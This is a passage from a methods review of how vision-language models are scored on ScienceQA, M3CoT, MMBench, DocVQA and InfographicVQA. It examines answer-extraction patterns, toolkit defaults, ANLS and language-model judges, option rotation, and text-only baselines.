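Lu and colleagues describe ScienceQA's formats with letters. The input is the question (Q), its context (C) and the multiple options (M). The output can contain the answer (A), a lecture with general background (L) and an explanation (E). In QCM→A, the model outputs only the answer, while in QCM→ALE it outputs the answer, then the lecture and the explanation.

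GPT-3's prompt has labelled lines for the question, the options and the context, followed by "Answer:". Two solved questions from the training set come before the test question. In the format with explanations, each solution begins with a sentence such as "The answer is C." and continues with "BECAUSE:", the lecture and the explanation. The model tends to follow the same pattern, so a program can find the letter easily. A current VLM given the question without the examples hasn't been shown this pattern. It might write "C", "Option C" or "It's a pull", and a program that searches only for the original pattern would miss all three.

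Placing the answer first also protects it from being cut off, because an output that reaches the length limit loses the end of the explanation instead. On 1,000 test questions, GPT-3 scored 73.6% with the answer first and 51.5% with the explanation first, followed by the lecture and then the answer. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to outputs that ended too early or used up the limit before reaching an answer.

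For models that generate text, the scoring rule is to choose the option most similar to the output. This works well for a short answer such as "It's a pull", but is of little use when the output stops halfway through a lecture about forces, since the most similar option may be one that merely appears in the lecture. A programmer could instead mark such outputs as wrong or pick an option at random, and this choice affects the score more than one might expect.

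Take a model that produces a readable answer for 90% of the items and gets 80% of those right. This alone gives it 72%. The other 10% of the outputs contain no answer that the program can find:

| Treatment of the missing 10% | Score on ScienceQA | Score on M3CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Mark them wrong | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Pick an option at random | 76.0% | 74.9% |
| Have a person read them, if 80% contain the right answer | 80.0% | 80.0% |

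A random pick is more likely to be right on ScienceQA because its items have fewer options on average. A model that never produced a readable answer would score about 40%. Random picks also make the score less repeatable. With 424 missing answers out of 4,241, two runs of the scorer on the same outputs would typically differ by a few tenths of a point.

How missing answers are scored also affects what GPT-3's drop to 51.5% means. If the order of the parts didn't affect accuracy, GPT-3 would still be right 73.6% of the time when it reached an answer. About 30% of its outputs would then have to lack an answer to produce the drop if missing answers counted as wrong, or about 65% if the program picked an option at random for them. Without knowing the rule, a reader cannot tell whether the model reached an answer most of the time.

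Some of the models in the original ScienceQA results score each option instead of writing text, and the option with the highest score is the answer. These models always give an answer, even if it is wrong. Comparing one of them with a model that writes text therefore means comparing two scoring methods as well as two models.

### M3CoT's reasoning prompt and regular expressions

Chen and colleagues tested models on M3CoT with four kinds of prompt. For direct answering, they used the format each model required, so the wording varied between models. Two other prompts asked the model to describe the image first, either in prose or as a graph of its contents.

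The chain-of-thought prompt, "Let's think step-by-step!", tells a model to reason but doesn't specify how to state the answer. The researchers extracted the answer with regular expressions, which are patterns of characters that a program searches for. A pattern might match a capital letter in brackets, or a letter after the words "the answer is". To illustrate how much the result depends on the pattern, the table applies three simple patterns to four hypothetical outputs for the tower question from M3CoT, all of which give the right answer, C.

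| Output | First letter in brackets | Last letter in brackets | Letter in brackets after "the answer is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is (C). | C | C | C |
| Option (B) ignores the wind vane, so the answer is (C). | B | C | C |
| (C), because (B) mentions only the time. | C | B | None |
| To indicate the time and wind direction. | None | None | None |

No pattern handles all four outputs. Taking the first letter penalises a model that considers and rejects other options before deciding, as a good chain-of-thought often does. Taking the last letter penalises a model that answers first and then explains why the other options are wrong. The strictest pattern makes few false matches but misses more answers. A change of prompt can therefore alter a model's score just by changing how the model phrases its answers, and anyone comparing direct answering with chain-of-thought has to rule this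 out before drawing conclusions about reasoning.

M3CoT's published results suggest that missing answers were counted as wrong. HuggingGPT, a system in which a language model calls other AI models as tools, scored 14.60%, while random guessing scores 28.56%. With more than 2,300 test items, bad luck cannot explain this gap. If the scoring program had replaced missing answers with random picks, those items would have scored at chance on average, making such a low total unlikely. If HuggingGPT's readable answers were no better than guesses, the program must have found no answer in about half of its outputs. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of such systems to bad planning, since the language model could not see the image when it chose which tools to use. That may well be true, but a score below chance reflects failures to answer more than the quality of the reasoning.

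### Default settings in the toolkits

Most researchers use a toolkit that downloads the items, prompts the model and calculates the score, rather than writing their own scorer. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most important toolkits for these benchmarks because it includes MMBench's official evaluation code.

VLMEvalKit has every model generate text and, by default, uses the same prompt template for all models on a given benchmark, according to OpenCompass' *A Toolkit for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models* (project documentation as of June 2026). Its developers explicitly do not aim to reproduce the exact scores in the benchmarks' original papers. They encourage model developers to add their own templates, since some models were trained to expect a particular format. Two scores from VLMEvalKit can therefore come from different prompts. A custom template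 may measure a model's ability more fairly, but it may also have been chosen because it gave the best score.

VLMEvalKit uses a language model to extract answers if the user has provided a key for one, and otherwise falls back on exact matching. Running MMBench without a key thus skips the second of its two official steps, and models that answer in words lose credit. In August 2025, the developers also revised the matching functions to send more outputs to the language model, which they say slightly raised scores on multiple-choice benchmarks. MMBench scores from 2024 and 2026 may therefore differ a little even for the same outputs.

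Two changes from September 2025 matter for reasoning models. The first is an option that uses the markers around a model's thinking to separate it from the final answer. OpenCompass strongly recommends this option for reasoning models, but the user has to switch it on. If the thinking stays in the output, a program that searches for answer letters may find one that the model considered and rejected. On DocVQA, a few lines of thinking would reduce a correct answer's ANLS to zero.

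The second change is to the format in which VLMEvalKit saves outputs, which users can switch from Excel to plain text. An Excel cell holds at most 32,767 characters, or roughly 5,500 English words. Longer outputs are cut off at the end, where a reasoning model normally puts its answer. In Excel, the models that reason at greatest length therefore lose the most answers, probably on the hardest items, so the results could wrongly suggest that long reasoning doesn't help.

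LMMs-Eval, another widely used toolkit, gives whoever sets up a benchmark more choice of output type. Its *Task Configuration* guide lists generated text as the default, but a task can instead use the probabilities that the model assigns to given answers. The program can then compare multiple-choice options directly, without extracting an answer, but the model writes no reasoning first. Each task also has its own text-generation settings, and the guide recommends a version number for most tasks. A score labelled only "LMMs-Eval" omits the version number and therefore doesn't identify the exact prompt and settings.

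For the free-text benchmarks, the most important part of a toolkit's prompt is usually an instruction to be brief. EvalScope, a third toolkit, begins its DocVQA prompt with "Answer the question according to the image using a single word or phrase." The prompt then asks for a last line that starts with "ANSWER:", and EvalScope scores the response with ANLS. The InfographicVQA prompt in EvalScope 1.5.1 has the same two parts. The first instruction discourages full sentences, which lower the ANLS score. The second leaves room for a model to reason before answering, so the two conflict slightly. A model that follows the first strictly will answer directly, while a reasoning model may write several paragraphs before the marked line.

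The marked line helps only if the program removes the "ANSWER: " label, which adds eight characters, including the space. If the label stayed in, a correct "(910) 741-0673" would score 0.64 and a correct "13" would score 0. With proper extraction, both get full credit, even after a page of reasoning. The official DocVQA scorer compares the whole output, so it would give the same response 0. A high ANLS score from a current model therefore usually reflects a prompt or extraction step that the original benchmark did not have.

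EvalScope also uses the validation splits by default, with 5,349 questions for DocVQA and 2,801 for InfographicVQA. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests from the UK AI Security Institute, uses the validation split of Mathew and colleagues' DocVQA too. The human scores come from the test splits, so a model that appears to match or beat them in one of these toolkits has answered different questions. The splits are random samples of the same collections, so scores should differ little between them, but even a small difference can matter when a model and the volunteers are less than a point apart.

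## Experiments that rescore the same models under different rules

Hand-worked examples show which errors a scorer can make, but not how often it makes them. To find out, researchers score the same model outputs in two or more ways, so any difference in the score must come from the scorer. Tests of option order keep the same questions and images but require new outputs, because the model has to see the options in a different order.

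These experiments measure scoring error well, but they cannot show whether an item tests reasoning. Even a perfect scorer gives credit when a model finds the right answer in the question's text without using the image.

### Reading MMBench outputs with and without a language model

Liu and colleagues scored models from 2023 and 2024 on MMBench's development split under CircularEval. They first used exact matching alone, then added GPT-4 to read the outputs that matching could not handle.

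| Model | Exact matching | With GPT-4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualGLM-6B | 19.4% | 36.1% | 16.7 |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 26.0% | 32.7% | 6.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 43.7% | 62.9% | 19.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 56.7% | 59.5% | 2.8 |
| Gemini-Pro-V | 70.4% | 70.9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4V | 71.8% | 74.3% | 2.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 72.9% | 76.4% | 3.5 |

The ranking changes too, because some models answer in words much more often than others. Qwen-VL-Plus scores 13 points below Qwen-VL-Chat under exact matching, but 3.4 points above it when GPT-4 helps interpret the answers. Answering with a letter doesn't indicate ability, since simple rules could extract the choice from more than 99% of the outputs of OpenFlamingo v2, one of the weakest models in the study.

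Extraction failures can lower a model's score more under CircularEval than in one-pass evaluation. GPT-4 extraction added 15.0 points to Qwen-VL-Plus's score in one-pass evaluation and 19.2 under CircularEval. For GPT-4V, the gain fell from 3.6 points to 2.5, probably because many of its unreadable outputs were on items it would have failed anyway.

Whether a language model is used to extract answers affects scores far more than which model is used. On the hard outputs that volunteers also read, GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers 91.5% of the time, InternLM2-7B, a small open model, 87%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 85%. Yet switching between these extractors changed each model's score by at most about 1.4 points, and the strongest models' scores by at most 0.3. The extractor handles only the outputs that the rules cannot parse, and many of its mistakes don't affect the score. For example, if the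 right answer is C, a vague output is marked wrong whether the extractor reads it as B or as no answer.

### Asking again with the options rotated

Liu and colleagues also compared one-pass evaluation with CircularEval, using GPT-4 to extract answers in both. The last column below shows each model's CircularEval score as a share of its one-pass score.

| Model | One-pass | CircularEval | Share kept |
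|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 85.1% | 74.3% | 87% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1% | 76.4% | 90% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8% | 79.1% | 94% |
| CogVLM-Chat-17B | 78.0% | 62.4% | 80% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 72.2% | 63.5% | 88% |
| VisualGLM-6B | 63.1% | 36.1% | 57% |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7% | 2.6% | 7% |

The ranking changed under CircularEval because the models kept different shares of their single-pass scores. InternLM-XComposer2 answered more consistently than the two models above it and moved from third place to first. CogVLM led mPLUG-Owl2 by 5.8 points in a single pass but trailed it by 1.1 points under CircularEval.

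OpenFlamingo's results are the best argument for the stricter rule. The model scored 36.7% in one pass, about what guessing would produce on items with two to four options, and it lost almost all of that score when the answer options were rotated. Liu and colleagues add that CircularEval separates models more clearly. For example, the larger version of LLaVA-v1.5 beat the smaller one by 2.1 points in one pass and by 4.7 under CircularEval.

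A wider gap is an improvement only if it reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. If a model answers a question correctly in three of four option orders, CircularEval gives it the same score on that question as a model that is never right. The first model may know the answer and be thrown off by one order, or it may be partly guessing, and the score doesn't distinguish these cases. Average accuracy is more useful to someone who will ask each question once. Consistency matters more for a claim about reasoning, because sound reasoning should not depend on where the answer appears in the list.

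Ikuta, Wöhler and Aizawa (2024) found CircularEval too strict for questions with six or seven options in *MangaUB*, their benchmark on Japanese comics. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would answer every rotation correctly on 66% of four-option items but only 48% of seven-option items. For the questions with six or seven options, they also report a score that gives credit if the model's most frequent answer across the rotations is correct and not tied with another.

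Voting still works against a model that always picks the same letter, because each rotation gives its vote to a different option. It is much less effective against random guessing. On a four-option item, a model that guesses independently in each pass gets credit about 19% of the time, compared with 0.4% under CircularEval and 25% with a single pass.

Another approach is to report accuracy and consistency separately, as *DocIntent* (2026) does for documents captured under four conditions. Alongside accuracy and ANLS, it gives the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all four. MMBench could do the same by publishing the average accuracy over all rotations next to the CircularEval score. The average cancels out a preference for one letter, and the gap between the two would show how inconsistent the model is. This would take more compute, because the program could no longer stop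 at a model's first error on an item.

### The same document answers under three metrics

The choice of scorer can change results even more when answers are free text. Liu and colleagues scored answers to 1,000 items from GQA, a set of short-answer questions about photographs, in two ways. Flamingo scored 33.6% and MiniGPT-4 22.4% by exact matching. When GPT-3.5 instead rated how close each answer was to the reference, from 1 to 5, their averages were almost identical, at 2.75 and 2.74. Under exact matching, MiniGPT-4 had lost credit for answers such as "leather bag is on right side", where the reference was "right". But GPT-3.5 sometimes rated answers too highly, such as when it gave a 5 to an answer about a woman where the reference was "girl".

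Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *DISCO*, using 500 questions each from DocVQA and InfographicVQA. They recorded ANLS, exact matches, and whether the reference answer appeared anywhere in the output. Some systems worked from the image and others from text extracted by an OCR program. The table shows the best setup of each kind for GPT-5 mini, and one result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

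| Benchmark | Model and input | Output contains the answer | ANLS | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | GPT-5 mini, OCR text | 0.876 | 0.841 | 0.744 |
| DocVQA | GPT-5 mini, image | 0.908 | 0.632 | 0.482 |
| DocVQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, image | 0.904 | 0.066 | 0.047 |
| InfographicVQA | GPT-5 mini, OCR text | 0.754 | 0.629 | 0.515 |
| InfographicVQA | GPT-5 mini, image | 0.785 | 0.186 | 0.102 |

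Claude 3.5 Sonnet's outputs contained the right answer about nine times in ten, yet it scored 0.066 on ANLS, DocVQA's official metric. The choice of metric also changes whether the image or OCR text appears to be the better input for GPT-5 mini. The model scores higher with the image if the answer only has to appear in the output, but higher with OCR text under ANLS or exact matching.

Benkirane and colleagues attribute the gap to wordy but correct answers. That is probably the main cause, but searching for the reference answer inside the output is too lenient. A short answer can match by accident, and an output that lists three possible totals may include the right one, so longer outputs have more chances to match. The researchers avoided language-model judges to keep their scores repeatable, so the true accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could lie anywhere between the exact-match and containment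 figures, though it is likely to be much nearer the containment figure.

Changing the prompt can have the same effect. When GPT-5 mini worked from text extracted by Microsoft's Azure OCR service, replacing a generic prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt raised exact matches on DocVQA from 45.4% to 72.0%. The share of outputs that contained the answer rose only from 81.4% to 84.6%, so most of the apparent improvement came from the form of the answers.

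### Where people disagree with ANLS

ANLS can also give too much credit. In *Where is this coming from?*, Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025) rescored models on the DocVQA and InfographicVQA leaderboards with their own metric, SMuDGE. It requires numbers to match exactly, apart from differences of scale such as thousands or millions, and gives credit for answers located near the correct one on the page. Of the top ten entries on the DocVQA leaderboard in September 2024, only the human baseline and Qwen2-VL kept their ranks under SMuDGE.

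The researchers then looked for questions on which ANLS and SMuDGE ranked two models' answers in opposite orders. Three people judged which answer deserved the higher score. Dropping cases without a majority left 28 pairs from DocVQA and 66 from InfographicVQA, and the judges agreed with SMuDGE on most pairs from each benchmark. Because the sample contains only pairs that the two metrics ranked differently, it doesn't show how often ANLS is wrong across a whole benchmark.

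For an InfographicVQA question about which age group uses social media the most, the reference answer is "18-29 year olds". ANLS gives 0.93 to the wrong answer "18-24 year olds" and only 0.53 to the correct answer "18-29 group". In another case, the judges preferred ANLS's score to SMuDGE's. The reference was "2.72", and SMuDGE gave no credit to "2. 72", which differs only by a space.

SMuDGE has its own weakness, because the version that the researchers used for most of their results bases three-quarters of the score on the answer's position. An output of "up to 1z milligrams" for "up to 12 milligrams" therefore gets 0.75, although the number is unreadable. This weighting suits someone who wants to trace an answer back to its place on the page, but the score doesn't measure whether the answer is correct.

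Members of the original DocVQA team have since changed their scoring. In *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains*, Llabrés, Serra Ortega and colleagues (2026) mark each answer either right or wrong. Their scorer first checks whether numbers with units, dates or version numbers match exactly. If that check fails, it removes punctuation and common articles and accepts an answer whose similarity to the reference is above 0.9.

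This rule would reject "1999" for "1998", which scores 0.75 under ANLS. But applied as written, it would still accept "18-24 year olds", because without the hyphens that string differs from the correct answer in only one character out of 14, a similarity of 0.93. A high threshold catches wrong digits better in short answers than in long ones.

The reliability of ANLS also depends on the language and length of the answers. *Synthetic Document Question Answering in Hungarian* calls ANLS a fine metric for the English DocVQA but reports that it often disagreed with human judgement on the paper's Hungarian questions. During training, ANLS always rose, even when accuracy as judged by a language model fell.

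ANLS does not work for paragraph-length answers. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) reports ANLS scores between 0.0 and 8.7 out of 100 for such answers, while a language-model judge gave scores from 37 to 92. One version of Qwen3.5-27B scored 91.8 with the judge and 0.0 on ANLS.

### ANLS* and answers with several parts

ANLS* extends ANLS to lists and to structured output such as the fields of a form. For a list, the scorer pairs the model's items with the reference items for the best match, regardless of order, then divides the total credit by the number of items, including any that are missing or invented. If the reference is Vancouver and Montreal, a list with only Vancouver gets half the credit.

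The ANLS* paper describes its metric as a drop-in replacement that leaves existing scores for plain strings unchanged. This is nearly true, but ANLS* gives half a point to an answer exactly on the threshold, such as "18" when the correct answer is "13".

ANLS* can also give too much credit when the reference is a list and the model outputs a single string, because the scorer then treats the list as a set of alternatives. If the reference lists two cities, a model that answers "Vancouver" as a string gets full credit, while the same answer in list form gets half. Researchers can avoid this by asking for a list. *Unchecked and Overlooked* (2025), a checkbox benchmark that uses ANLS*, prompts models to give the value as a Python list.

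ANLS* still compares characters rather than meaning. It gives "0.199999999" a score of 0 when the reference is "0.2", and "31.Dec 2023" a score of 0.58 when the reference is "31.12.2023". It therefore does little to improve the scoring of the single-string answers that make up most of DocVQA.

### How accurate language-model judges are

A language-model judge can mark an answer as correct even if it writes a date in a different format or puts the right answer in a full sentence. *DocScope* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on 150 answers to questions about long documents. All of them agreed with the human labels more than 96% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 96.6% of the time, with about five disagreements.

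Llabrés and colleagues decided against LLM judges because they cost money, their scores are hard to reproduce, and they are biased. Cost is now the weakest of these objections for a benchmark the size of DocVQA. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 0.4 cents per question as a judge in DocScope, so judging DocVQA's 5,188 test questions once at that price would cost about $21.

Bias is a more serious problem, especially when models score close to 100%. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 3.4% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 3.4% of incorrect ones. A model with a true accuracy of 98% would then score

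$$0.98 \times 0.966 + 0.02 \times 0.034 \approx 94.7\%$$

The judge would cause most of the errors in that score. The researchers would need human-labelled answers to correct for them, and a sample of 150 gives only a rough estimate of the error rate.

Judges also differ from one another. The Hungarian benchmark uses Llama 3.1 405B as its judge because GPT-4o marked answers more harshly than people did, while Llama's judgements were closer to theirs. Scores from different judges are therefore no more comparable than scores from different metrics.

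A precise prompt can prevent some judging errors. Vu, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images*, use a judge alongside ANLS for both document benchmarks. They prompt the judge to compare text by meaning but require an exact match for numbers, and to score a list by the share of its parts that are right. A judge that followed these instructions would reject "18-24 year olds" and accept "18-29 group".

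### Outputs with no readable answer

Early models on MMBench often answered with a phrase that the extractor had to interpret. A reasoning model may give no answer at all, because it can reach the output limit before it finishes reasoning. In a text-only study, *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), about 95% of the outputs from two reasoning models contained no readable choice under a tight limit. The researchers then let the models finish and asked for the choice in a fixed format, with one follow-up request if necessary. This gave a readable answer in at least 96% of cases for every affected model. A better extractor could not have achieved this with the original outputs, because they contained no answer to extract.

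The same thing happens with documents. In an example from Llabrés and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking was asked to find the last stand along an avenue on a map and had produced no answer after 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) of thinking. Their scorer counts such outputs as wrong.

Answer extraction can fail often for one VLM even when the average extraction rate is high. On a Vietnamese benchmark of multiple-choice questions with images, *VMMU* (2025) reports that a program could extract answers from an average of 99.33% of outputs from proprietary models and 95.07% from open ones, but only 77.14% from Llama-4-Maverick. If missing answers count as wrong, that model cannot score above about 77% even if every answer it gives is correct.

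Pattern matching also tends to fail more often on harder tests. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), it failed on 5.2% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's outputs on an easy set of school-science questions, and on 47.4% of its outputs on MMLU-Pro, a much harder exam. Counting these outputs as wrong makes MMLU-Pro look even harder than it is.

Output length can also bias comparisons between prompts. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested whether compressing the language that models read and write changes their accuracy on text questions. Some models appeared to improve, but on a set of science and mathematics questions, the answer extractor could read only 49.2% of one model's ordinary outputs, and 38.7 percentage points more when the language was compressed. The paper therefore reports a gain only if the extractor could read at least 95% of the ordinary outputs. The same check would be useful when comparing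 direct answering with chain-of-thought.

Different toolkits, or different settings of one toolkit, can produce the same kind of gap. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) used VLMEvalKit but replaced the toolkit's exact matching with a GPT-based extractor, because it considered exact matching unreliable for wordy outputs. The early MMBench results suggest that two laboratories testing Qwen-VL-Plus on the same items could have published scores 19 points apart if one used exact matching alone and the other used GPT-4.

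*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), a study of reasoning models, avoids this problem by rerunning every benchmark with a single extractor, a small version of Qwen3. It also saves each raw output before extraction, so the outputs can be rescored later with another scorer without rerunning the models.

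## Experiments that take away the image or the question

To test whether a model uses the image, researchers withhold it and ask the same questions again, because rescoring the model's existing outputs cannot show this. The resulting score, called the text-only baseline, can come from a language model without vision or from a VLM that receives no image.

If a model can answer an item correctly without the image, its correct answer with the image is not evidence of visual reasoning, though the model may still have used the image. A low text-only baseline shows that a benchmark tests vision, but not that it tests reasoning. For example, models do badly without the image when asked whether a picture is a photo or a painting, because the question doesn't reveal the answer. Yet recognising the style takes no reasoning.

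### ScienceQA without its images

A text-only score on ScienceQA is informative only for the half of its items that have an image. The GPT-3 results of Lu and colleagues don't provide such a score, because the model received captions of the images.

*MMEvalPro* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran the experiment on 1,200 of the items that have images. Language models received the question, the options and one solved example showing the answer format. VLMs received the question, the options and the image, but no example.

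| Who answered | Saw the image? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 35.53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 61.85% |
| GPT-4o | No | 67.62% |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 68.57% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Yes | 66.76% |
| Graduate students | Yes | 76.92% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 84.13% |

Llama 3 8B, a small language model, did better without the images than LLaVA-1.5-13B did with them. For GPT-4o, the image added 16.5 points. About two-thirds of its margin over random guessing was available from the text:

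$$\frac{67.62 - 35.53}{84.13 - 35.53} \approx 0.66$$

Huang and colleagues also judged that 43.08% of ScienceQA's image items don't need the image. For example, anyone who knows that falcons catch prey with their feet can answer an item about a falcon without seeing the picture. A model that got all of these items right and guessed on the rest would score about 63% (0.4308 + 0.5692 × 0.3553). The language models scored close to this, so unnecessary images and guessing could explain most of the result, even if the models hadn't memorised the items.

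The researchers then wrote two extra questions for each item, one about what the image shows and one about the knowledge involved, and gave credit only if a model answered all three correctly. GPT-4o's score without images fell from 67.62% to 10.30%, while its score with images fell to 49.68%. Some drop was inevitable because three questions are harder to get right than one, but the gap between the scores with and without images grew from 16.5 to 39.4 points. The stricter rule is therefore much better than ScienceQA's own at distinguishing answers that use the image from guesses.

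*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports a similar result from eight language models. For 57.2% of the ScienceQA items in the study, at least six of the models answered correctly without seeing an image. Luck cannot explain this, because if all eight guessed independently, six or more would be right only about 14% of the time on a two-option item and about 0.4% of the time on a four-option item.

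However, the paper overstates how far the models were above chance. It lists random choice at 24.2% on ScienceQA, as if nearly every item had four options. *DDCoT* (2023), which reprints the original baselines, gives 40.08% for the items with images. A text-only score of 65% is about 25 points above chance rather than 41.

### MMBench's filter and GPT-4's 2.9%

Liu and colleagues tried to remove items from MMBench that don't need the image. They gave the text of each item to several language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. When more than half answered correctly, a person checked the item and removed it if it was unsuitable. GPT-4 Turbo then took the filtered test without images and scored 2.9% under CircularEval, a score Liu and colleagues describe as random level.

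That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 had helped to filter out items it could answer, so a version of GPT-4 was likely to do badly on the rest. A better check would use a language model that was not used in the filtering.

CircularEval also pushes the score of any model that guesses towards zero, as it did with OpenFlamingo v2, so GPT-4 Turbo's 2.9% is compatible with a one-pass score of a third or more. The rule can also hide the effect of real hints in the text. If the wording lets a model rule out two of four options and the model guesses between the other two in each pass, it will be right half the time in one-pass evaluation but will pass CircularEval on only one item in 16.

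Refusals to answer without a picture may have lowered GPT-4 Turbo's MMBench score further. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, the model scored 10.1% without images on SEED-Bench, another multiple-choice benchmark, where random choice gets 24.3%. It scored 26.8% when the researchers added two solved examples to the prompt to reduce refusals. Liu and colleagues gave no examples in their MMBench test.

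GPT-4 Turbo's few correct answers were unevenly distributed. It scored 0.6% on questions about the image as a whole but 7.4% on questions about relations, such as how two people might be related. If the test split has the same mix of items as the whole benchmark, about two-thirds of its correct answers came from the reasoning branch, which makes up 36% of the items. This could mean that the reasoning questions contain more hints, or that more of them have two options.

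Text-only scores are also available for the version of MMBench that preceded the April 2024 revision. On its development split, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.2% without examples and 15.5% with two, while Qwen1.5-72B, an open language model, scored 21.1% with two. These scores evidently use CircularEval, since the paper gives chance as zero. The revision probably removed many items that models could answer from the text, but GPT-4 Turbo's drop cannot show how many, because that model was used in the filtering.

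The same paper ran VLMs with and without the images, which is a better test because the model stays the same:

| VLM | ScienceQA, no image | ScienceQA, image | MMBench, no image | MMBench, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 68.2% | 81.4% | 17.6% | 69.6% |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 66.3% | 80.6% | 16.7% | 68.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64.1% | 68.7% | 19.5% | 65.0% |
| Yi-VL-34B | 68.6% | 75.3% | 23.2% | 71.5% |
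| InternLM-XComposer2 | 71.9% | 96.7% | 26.2% | 79.6% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 4.6 points higher with the image than without it on ScienceQA, and 45.5 points higher on MMBench. MMBench's CircularEval scoring rule exaggerates this contrast by lowering the scores without images, but the difference is too large for the rule to explain fully. Answering MMBench questions depended on the images even before the benchmark was revised. It is still unclear how much reasoning the questions require once a model has seen the image.

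The paper also compares each VLM, run without images, with the language model inside it, and treats a higher score for the VLM as a sign that test items had leaked into its training data. Yi-VL-34B, for example, scored 68.6% on ScienceQA, 15 points above its language model's 53.6%. But two solved examples alone raised the language model's score to 67.9%, so most of the gap may reflect practice with the answer format. Contamination is a more plausible explanation for InternLM-XComposer2, whose language model scored about 64% with or without examples.

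### M3CoT's experts and the hidden image

To find M3CoT items that don't need the image, Chen and colleagues used human experts rather than language models. The experts read only the text and the rationale, then judged whether the reasoning needed the image.

This procedure checks whether the written explanation depends on the picture, not whether the answer does. In the tower item, the rationale needs the image because nobody could infer from the text that the roof has a wind vane. But one of the wrong options is "Only to indicate the time", and experienced test-takers know that options containing "only" are often wrong. A model that has learned this pattern could choose "To indicate the time and wind direction" without seeing the tower.

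The experts would also have had trouble noticing such hints because they could see the rationale. Someone who has just read why an answer is right will find it hard to judge how easily others could guess it. Asking people to answer from the question and options alone would have been a more direct test.

Chen and colleagues' main M3CoT results include no text-only baseline, but one score is indirect evidence that the text contains few easy hints. LLaVA-v1.5-13B scored 27.05% with direct answering, slightly below random guessing, although it had both the text and the image. If the text had contained many easy hints, the model should have done better. However, it reached 39.52% with a chain-of-thought prompt, so the direct score probably understates what it could do. Later language models may also find hints that this one missed. An easy way to check would be to run a current model on M3CoT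 without the images and compare its score with random guessing.

### Reading a document's text without seeing the page

On DocVQA and InfographicVQA, a model given only the question can rarely answer correctly. It might guess a yes/no answer or a common number such as "2", but not the extension number on a voucher. The shortcut that matters here is to run an OCR program on the page and pass the extracted words to a language model, without the layout, lines, icons or pictures.

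Such a system still uses the image, because the OCR program has to read it. Its success shows that recognising the characters was enough, without any further use of the page's appearance. The questions may still need reasoning. For example, a language model given the words "77% working from home" can subtract to find the share who are not.

When DocVQA appeared in 2020, BERT, which read only the OCR text, outscored M4C, which also used visual features. *Capability-Routed Visual Retrieval and Evidence Threading for Long-Context Document Question Answering* (2026) reprints the original scores. On the test split, the best version of BERT reached 0.665 ANLS and the best version of M4C reached 0.391. Another version of BERT, trained on SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia passages but never on DocVQA, still scored 0.475. A large part of DocVQA was therefore ordinary reading comprehension once an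 OCR program had transcribed the page.

The DocVQA team then built InfographicVQA from images whose meaning depends more on layout and graphics, so that systems that only read text would do poorly, as they did at first. The best early model, LayoutLM, scored 0.272, even though it used each word's position on the page as well as its text.

Language models have since become much better at working from text alone. Benkirane and colleagues tested OCR text, direct image input, and a third setup in which a VLM transcribes the page for a language model. The scores below are the share of outputs that contain the reference answer.

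| Benchmark | OCR program, then language model | VLM transcript, then language model | VLM directly from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.908 |
| InfographicVQA | 0.754 | 0.711 | 0.785 |

On both benchmarks, answering from OCR text scored about 96% as high as answering from the page image. Seeing the page raised the DocVQA score by 3.2 points, or about 16 questions out of 500, and some of that may be chance. The choice of OCR program made as much difference, with Microsoft's Azure service scoring 3.3 points higher than one from Mistral.

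Scores on InfographicVQA seem to drop more when a VLM writes the transcript than when an OCR program does. Benkirane and colleagues attribute this to the loss of spatial and visual cues when a model turns a graphic into running text. That is plausible, but the OCR program's transcript also lacks colours and icons, and it led to a better score, so the quality of the VLM's transcription may be part of the explanation.

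These results show that a system can score high on either benchmark with little visual understanding beyond reading, but not that a VLM with the same score answered the questions that way. The OCR system and the VLM may also have failed on different questions, in which case more questions depend on the page's appearance than the three-point gap suggests.

### Training a text-only model on the test set

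A model that does badly without images might do better if it learned patterns in how people or programs wrote the questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measure how much a model can learn from these patterns. They split a test set into five parts, train the language model Qwen2-7B on the questions, options and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth, without showing it images at either stage. They repeat this until they have tested on every part.

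For multiple-choice items, the score is the average probability that the model gives to the right option. For numerical questions, it depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The difference between the scores before and after training shows how much the model learned from patterns in the test set, rather than what it already knew.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
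|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (objects and depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (filtered to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

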